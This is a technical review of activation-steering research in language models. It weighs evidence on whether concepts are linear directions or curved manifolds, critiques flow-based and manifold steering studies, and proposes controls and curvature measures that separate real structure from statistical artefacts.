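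The comparison also lacks the controls that Makarov used. A strength of 1 means one unit in activation space for linear steering but one unit in the polynomial coordinates for Curveball, so the two scales don't correspond. The table also compares the methods without matching them for fluency. Linear steering hardly affected any of the four behaviours in Phi but raised Phi's trait scores by 61 to 90 points, which suggests that the range of strengths may have suited one task better than the other.

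As further evidence, Raval and colleagues grouped the activations that lack a behaviour into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster from its paired examples. The vectors pointed in different directions. Selecting activations by cluster could produce this pattern even if the concept were a single shift. Suppose that the two activations in each pair share the prompt's content and differ by a fixed vector m, and that each activation also has its own random noise. A cluster on the left will contain many activations that noise pushed left. Their partners didn't get the same push, so the average difference in that cluster is m plus a movement to the right. In clusters on the right, the extra movement is to the left.

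### Why a steering vector can fail for a straight concept

Raval and colleagues cite the uneven results of vector steering as a reason to doubt linearity. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai give another explanation for these results. They built difference-of-means vectors from 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They defined steerability as how fast a model's preference for the target answer rises as steering strength increases.

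The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Part of this correlation may be due to vector length, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also makes each unit of steering strength change the activations more. But the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual difference vectors, which doesn't depend on the steering vector's length, predicted steerability nearly as well.

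To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations of the form

x = av₀ + Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ

where v₀ is the concept's direction, the other vᵢ are the directions of unrelated features, and only some of the bᵢ are non-zero. The coefficient a has a different distribution in each class. Every feature is a straight direction by construction, yet the difference of means recovered v₀ well in some cases and badly in others. The signal-to-noise ratio tracked the cosine between the recovered and the true direction very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Its correlation with the number of active unrelated features was −0.33, and with the greatest overlap between feature directions it was −0.01.

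The shifted-Gaussian example from earlier shows how large this error can be. Each class has unit variance in 2,000 dimensions, and the concept is a shift of length 5. With n examples in each class, the noise in the difference of means has an average squared length of 4,000/n. The cosine between the estimated and the true shift is therefore about

√(25 / (25 + 4,000/n))

which is 0.62 for 100 examples and 0.93 for 1,000. More examples would not fix a systematic overlap. If the two sets of texts also differ in length, and length moves activations just as far in a perpendicular direction, the cosine can't rise above 0.71 however many texts there are.

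An inaccurate vector can also make a nonlinear method look more different from linear steering than it is. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steers by learning changes to a model's attention weights, so the effect on activations depends on the context. The paper compares the average displacement for each concept with the difference of means and finds that the agreement varies between concepts. It notes that low agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. With 100 examples in the shifted-Gaussian case, even a method that moved every activation by exactly the right shift would have a cosine of 0.62 with the estimated vector.

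Bhattarai and Alhanai's evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability. They assumed linearity when creating their artificial data, so results from those data can't show that real concepts are linear. The results do show that we should expect noisy data to produce unreliable steering vectors even when every concept is a direction.

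### What unrestricted nonlinear maps can find

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that responding to the limits of linear methods by searching for concepts with more flexible ones can go badly wrong. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an invertible map from activations to new coordinates and assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They swap these coordinates between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange accuracy.

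Most of this work allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the variable, and put it in the assigned coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of the map can produce an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect score therefore gives no information about how the network solves the task, because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation.

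The experiments confirm that training can find such maps. For one task, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

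Linear maps gave more plausible results, with accuracy that rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes also scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task.

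The flexible maps worked on new sentences that used names from the training data, but their accuracy was low when the names were new. A map that captured how the model tracks the two people should have worked with new names too.

Learned steering flows raise a similar concern. The FLAS network could learn to produce activations that lead to the target text without following the geometry the model itself uses to represent the concept. Its high scores on unseen concepts don't show whether it follows that geometry.

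## Tests that separate structure from artefact

### Reading an endpoint map by its Jacobian

Good steering scores are compatible with many kinds of endpoint map. The map's Jacobian (its matrix of local slopes) helps to tell them apart, and automatic differentiation can compute it for a trained flow. Comparing it across many activations distinguishes three cases:

| Displacement | Jacobian | Kind of map | Example |
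|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | The identity matrix everywhere | Shift | Difference of means |
| Varies | One matrix everywhere | Affine | AcT, or SAKE's formula |
| Varies | Varies | Nonlinear | A map that stretches one cluster more than another |

An affine map doesn't require any curved structure. Two Gaussian clouds with unequal covariances have an affine Brenier map, whose Jacobian at every point is the matrix A from SAKE's formula. FLAS's endpoint map moves different tokens in different directions, so it isn't a single shift. Testing whether it is affine would require varying one token's activation while holding the earlier tokens fixed.

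A transport map is fitted to two sampled distributions, so its Jacobian can vary because of how the texts were sampled rather than because of the concept. Suppose that a concept always adds the same vector, and that the texts cover two topics. Along one direction perpendicular to that vector, activations for the first topic centre on −3 and those for the second on 3, each with standard deviation 1. All other directions are independent of the topic. The source texts are split evenly between the topics, but 80% of the target texts are on the second, so the Brenier map must carry some activations from one topic to the other. Along the topic direction it sends −4 to −3.26, −3 to 1.47, and 3 to 3.49, and its slope is 2.03 at −3 but only 0.70 at 3. All of this nonlinearity comes from the difference in topic mix, and giving both sets of texts the same mix would remove it.

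A simple map can mislead too. On the idealised weekday circle, the Brenier map from Monday to Thursday was a pure shift, although Tuesday and Wednesday lay off the straight line joining the two. One has to test the intermediate activations to learn about those days.

### Steering along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight routes through the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B with routes along a fitted manifold. The model was given questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For these tasks, the manifold is a smooth curve.

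To fit the curve, they took the last token's activations at layer 28 and kept the 64 directions of greatest variance. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, so that "two days after Monday" and "one day after Tuesday" both count towards Wednesday. They then ran a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, through the averages in order. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs in much the same way, using the probability of each possible answer and the combined probability of all other tokens.

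For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, they placed 50 points along each route, inserted each point into 16 prompts and recorded the output probabilities. They measured how far an output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output curve by

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. Adding this up over the 50 points gives the route's energy, so a low energy means that the outputs stayed close to those the model produces naturally.

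| Task | Answers | Prompts | Energy, straight route | Energy, curved route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 24 | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 91 | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved route had about a third of the straight route's energy in every task, but the absolute difference varied more between tasks. For ages, the average distance per point corresponds to an overlap Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) of about 76% on the straight route and 90% on the curve. For weekdays, the overlaps are 98% and 99%, so the straight route's outputs are either only slightly unnatural or very unnatural for a short stretch.

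The two routes differ more visibly in the order of the answers. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an interactive account of the weekday task, shows that steering along the curve shifts probability from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. On the straight route, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and partway along the model favours tokens that aren't days.

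Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a sequence of distributions on the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from the straight line between two averages. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means lying exactly on that curve, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

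This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the search used only outputs and started from a straight path. But for three of the tasks, the search included a small penalty on activations whose length differed from a length interpolated between those of the two ends. Activations on the straight line between the ends are never longer than the interpolated length and are usually shorter, so the penalty by itself tends to bow a path outwards. The weekday search had no such penalty and still scored 0.77.

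The approach also worked with surfaces. After the model read a long random walk on a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, its activations for those words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed either the row or the column, with little effect on the other. In a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred frames. The numerical comparison for the car is weaker because it derives the output distribution from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve.

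### What intermediate points add, and what the curve assumes

The FLAS loss does not constrain the early part of the path. Inserting intermediate activations into the model supplies the missing constraint, because the model has to produce an output from each one. The competing hypotheses also make different predictions under this test. If the weekdays lay in order on a straight line, the straight route from Monday to Wednesday would pass through Tuesday.

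Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison of the two routes isn't a fair test of shape, because they also varied how much of the prompt's activation they replaced. They replaced all of it on the straight route, but only the 64 leading components on the curve. Keeping the rest of the activation could itself make the outputs more natural.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran both routes within the 64 components, on the same tasks but with the instruction-tuned version of the model. The energies they report can be compared with one another but not with those above. The last two columns give the share of points at which the model's most likely token was a possible answer.

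| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, curved | Possible answers, straight | Possible answers, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 40.7% | 47.6% |

The curve's advantage nearly disappears. The weekday result is weak evidence because neither route made the model name a day very often. The letter result is more informative. The curve's energy was 11% lower for letters, compared with 65% lower in the original study. The method of replacing activations may therefore explain part of the original advantage, although the model and prompts also differed.

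Oozeer and colleagues tested a third route, which replaces the whole activation and follows a learned measure of how much each movement changes the output. Its energy on weekdays was only 0.0085, but it did worse than the other two on letters and ages. On weekdays they also computed the measure exactly, and the exact and learned versions gave paths that differed by just 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this to mean that the learned measure is accurate, but the paths would also agree this closely if both hardly left the straight line. Testing a straight route that replaces the whole activation would show whether this happened, and Oozeer and colleagues list that test among the most direct follow-ups.

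The fitted curve also depends on the researcher's choices. Oozeer and colleagues point out that it needs a label for every prompt, an order for the answers and a decision about whether the curve closes. A closed curve has two routes between any two points. From Monday to Friday, the route through Wednesday takes four steps and the route through Sunday takes three.

Because the spline passes through every average, it is almost bound to produce the intermediate answers in order. Its success is good evidence that the averages don't lie on a straight line, if the straight route fails under the same kind of replacement. It is weaker evidence for a smooth curve between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) inserts activations along straight segments between neighbouring averages, for concepts such as temperature and colour. If a route like this did as well as the spline,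 the smooth bends would be unnecessary.

Noise in the averages can also add curvature. Each age's average comes from about ten prompts. Suppose the true averages for 91 ages lay one unit apart on a straight line, and sampling noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 64 coordinates. Neighbouring estimates would then be about 3 units apart, so a route through all of them would be about three times as long as the line.

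The same reasoning applies to a correlation that Wurgaft and colleagues treat as evidence of shared geometry. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.999 for both letters and ages. But if a curve passes in order through 91 numbered random points in 64 dimensions, the distance along it grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Distances along curves through two such sets would therefore correlate almost perfectly, even though the sets share no geometry except the numbering.

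### Whether intermediate activations are typical

Another test is whether the activations along a route resemble ones the model produces by itself. In February 2026, Luo, Feng and colleagues introduced a tool that could help, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. GLP is a flow-matching model that turns random noise into activations. They trained versions of it on a billion activations, taken from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters as they processed web text.

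The Fréchet distance, used to check GLP's samples, compares the means and covariances of two sets. For the 8B model, GLP's samples scored 5.93 against real activations, while two sets of real activations scored 2.60. This check can't show that GLP has learned any curved structure, because samples from a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score well.

In a second, more demanding check, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations with an equal part of noise, used GLP to restore them, and put the results back into the model. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions.

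The same procedure can repair steered activations. It made text more fluent at a given concept strength, both for sparse autoencoder directions and for personality traits. In a test on sentiment, it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. A vector that long would move activations outside a flat cloud as well as a curved one, so the improvement isn't evidence of curvature.

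Luo and colleagues suggest that a high GLP loss might indicate unusual activations, but they don't test this. To apply the idea to steering, one could mix each point z on a route with fresh noise ε many times and measure how badly GLP predicts ε − z. If a concept is curved, the losses should differ from those of natural activations in the middle of the straight route, but not along the curve.

But the loss needn't be higher for unusual points. Suppose natural activations form a standard Gaussian cloud in 2,000 dimensions and GLP is ideal. When the input is equal parts activation and noise, GLP's average loss at an activation z is the squared length of z plus 2,000.

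| Point | Squared length | GLP loss | Typicality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | about 2,000 | about 4,000 | about 1 |
| Midpoint of two independent activations | about 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 0.5 |
| Centre of the cloud | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

The centre has the lowest loss of all, although natural activations almost never come near it. A useful test must therefore treat unusually low losses as suspicious too. The last column shows a statistic from *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), which does this more directly:

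T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

Here s(x) is the gradient of the log density, and κ(x) is minus the sum of the log density's second derivatives with respect to each coordinate. For a standard Gaussian, T is the squared length of x divided by the number of dimensions.

The midpoint in the table is atypical even though the cloud is flat. An atypical midpoint therefore does not by itself show that a concept is curved, and it has to be compared with the midpoint of a flat cloud of the same spread. Using averages as endpoints causes a similar problem, because averaging removes much of the variation that gives individual activations their length.

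GLP also has no information about the concept or the surrounding text. A point between Monday and Thursday could be typical of a text about cooking. GLP models one token at one layer. For the 8B model that is layer 15, but the weekday experiments used layer 28.

Typicality can only mean statistical resemblance to natural activations, because an exact match would be too strict a requirement. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, in a realistically initialised model, adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt would produce, and it extends the result to trained models.

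### Controls for a learned flow

The table sets out controls for the paths of FlowSteer and FLAS. For those paths, all of them are proposals.

| Proposed control | Result if the bend reflects the concept | Result if the bend is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flat data: make each target by adding one fixed vector to a source activation | Paths become straight | Paths still bend |
| Planted curved data: move activations along a known arc | Paths follow the arc | Paths bend much as they do on flat data |
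| A different coupling | The bend keeps its shape | The bend grows, shrinks or reverses |
| Finer solver steps | The path stays the same | The path or its endpoint changes |
| New random seeds | Every run gives the same bend | Runs reach equally good endpoints by different routes |
| Gaussian clouds with the real means and one shared covariance | The bend mostly disappears | The bend is about as large |
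| A chord (the straight line between the path's two ends), tested at intermediate points | Outputs along the chord are less fluent or out of order | The chord does as well as the path |

Some of these controls can show that a bend is an artefact but cannot confirm that it reflects structure in the activations. For example, the bend that random pairing produces for a pure shift would remain with every change of seed and every accurate solver. Changing the coupling would reveal that this bend is an artefact, and the Gaussian baseline would show how large it is. Two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance differ only by a shift, so any bend in the baseline must come from the method. Only bending beyond the baseline would be a sign of further structure in the activations.

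The planted arc should reveal the artefact in FlowSteer, because flow matching receives activations from the two ends of the arc and none from the middle, and these data don't show the route between them. Following the arc anyway would be a surprising success.

FLAS learns from text, so it needs a different kind of planted data. One could steer the frozen language model with a fixed vector, collect the text it writes, and train FLAS on that text. Adding the same vector would then be an ideal endpoint map, and any bend in the learned path would be unnecessary. FLAS also has no coupling to change, so the closest equivalent is to retrain it without the diversity penalty and see whether the paths still bend.

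The chord test is the most direct of these for FLAS. It would compare the fluency of text the language model generates from points on the learned path and from points on the chord, the straight line between an unsteered activation and its endpoint at T = 2. The points compared should produce text that expresses the concept equally strongly, much as Makarov matched methods for toxicity. This comparison doesn't depend on the missing control for network depth, because the endpoint is already computed.

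Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, have used several controls of this kind, though not on a learned flow. They gave three language models about 2,000 personas and represented each persona by its average activation over 40 questions. They then tested whether distances between these averages predict which of two personas behaves more like a third, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

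| Distance | Correct |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, rescaled by the overall covariance | 64.3% |
| Shortest route through neighbouring personas | 65.8% |
| Shortest route, rescaled by the local covariance | 68.2% |

The second row is a flat baseline because rescaling keeps straight lines straight. It accounts for 2.2 of the 6.1 points gained. Xu and colleagues also checked their distances on artificial surfaces where the true distances were known, and compared curvature among personas in equally crowded regions.

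They then steered towards intermediate personas. For the pairs where the route through neighbours was longest relative to the straight line, steering along that route gave more consistent responses than steering along the straight line (0.72 against 0.58). But a route that stays close to real personas would probably do better even in a flat cloud, because the midpoint of a straight line is atypical there too. Running the same procedure on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much of the distance result depends on curvature. The steering result needs a separate comparison, because Gaussian points don't correspond to personas.

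### Measuring curvature in the full space

Researchers often plot paths using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. Projecting onto these directions can turn a disorderly path into a smooth curve.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for random walks with many steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Each step goes in an independent random direction, so successive steps are nearly at right angles. Yet the k-th principal component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

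cos(πkt/n) / k

If x = cos(πt/n) is the position along the first component, the position along the second is (2x² − 1)/2, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A walk with no preferred direction therefore looks like a smooth arch. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections closely matched the predicted curves.

If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component aligns with the drift and the others look like those of a walk without drift. An almost straight path with a little random wandering can therefore appear to bend smoothly, especially if the plot stretches its second axis.

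*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) discusses a related artefact, which Shinn (2023) calls "phantom oscillations". PCA can show waves that aren't in the data because of noise, small misalignments between observations, or gradual change along a continuum such as time. Typically each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Ages form a continuum too, so an arch or a wave in a plot of their activations is weak evidence about the shape of the concept.

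Calculating curvature from all the coordinates is safer, using either the cosines between steps or the ratio of the path's length to its chord's. The FLAS cosines pass this test. In a random walk, every pair of steps would have a cosine near zero, so the consistent direction of the late FLAS steps isn't an artefact of the plot.

Projection can also hide a path's departure from a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared their searched paths with the activation curve only in the directions that contain 99% of the curve's variance, so a searched path could move far from the curve in other directions without lowering its score. It would be useful to report the full-space distance between the two paths as well.
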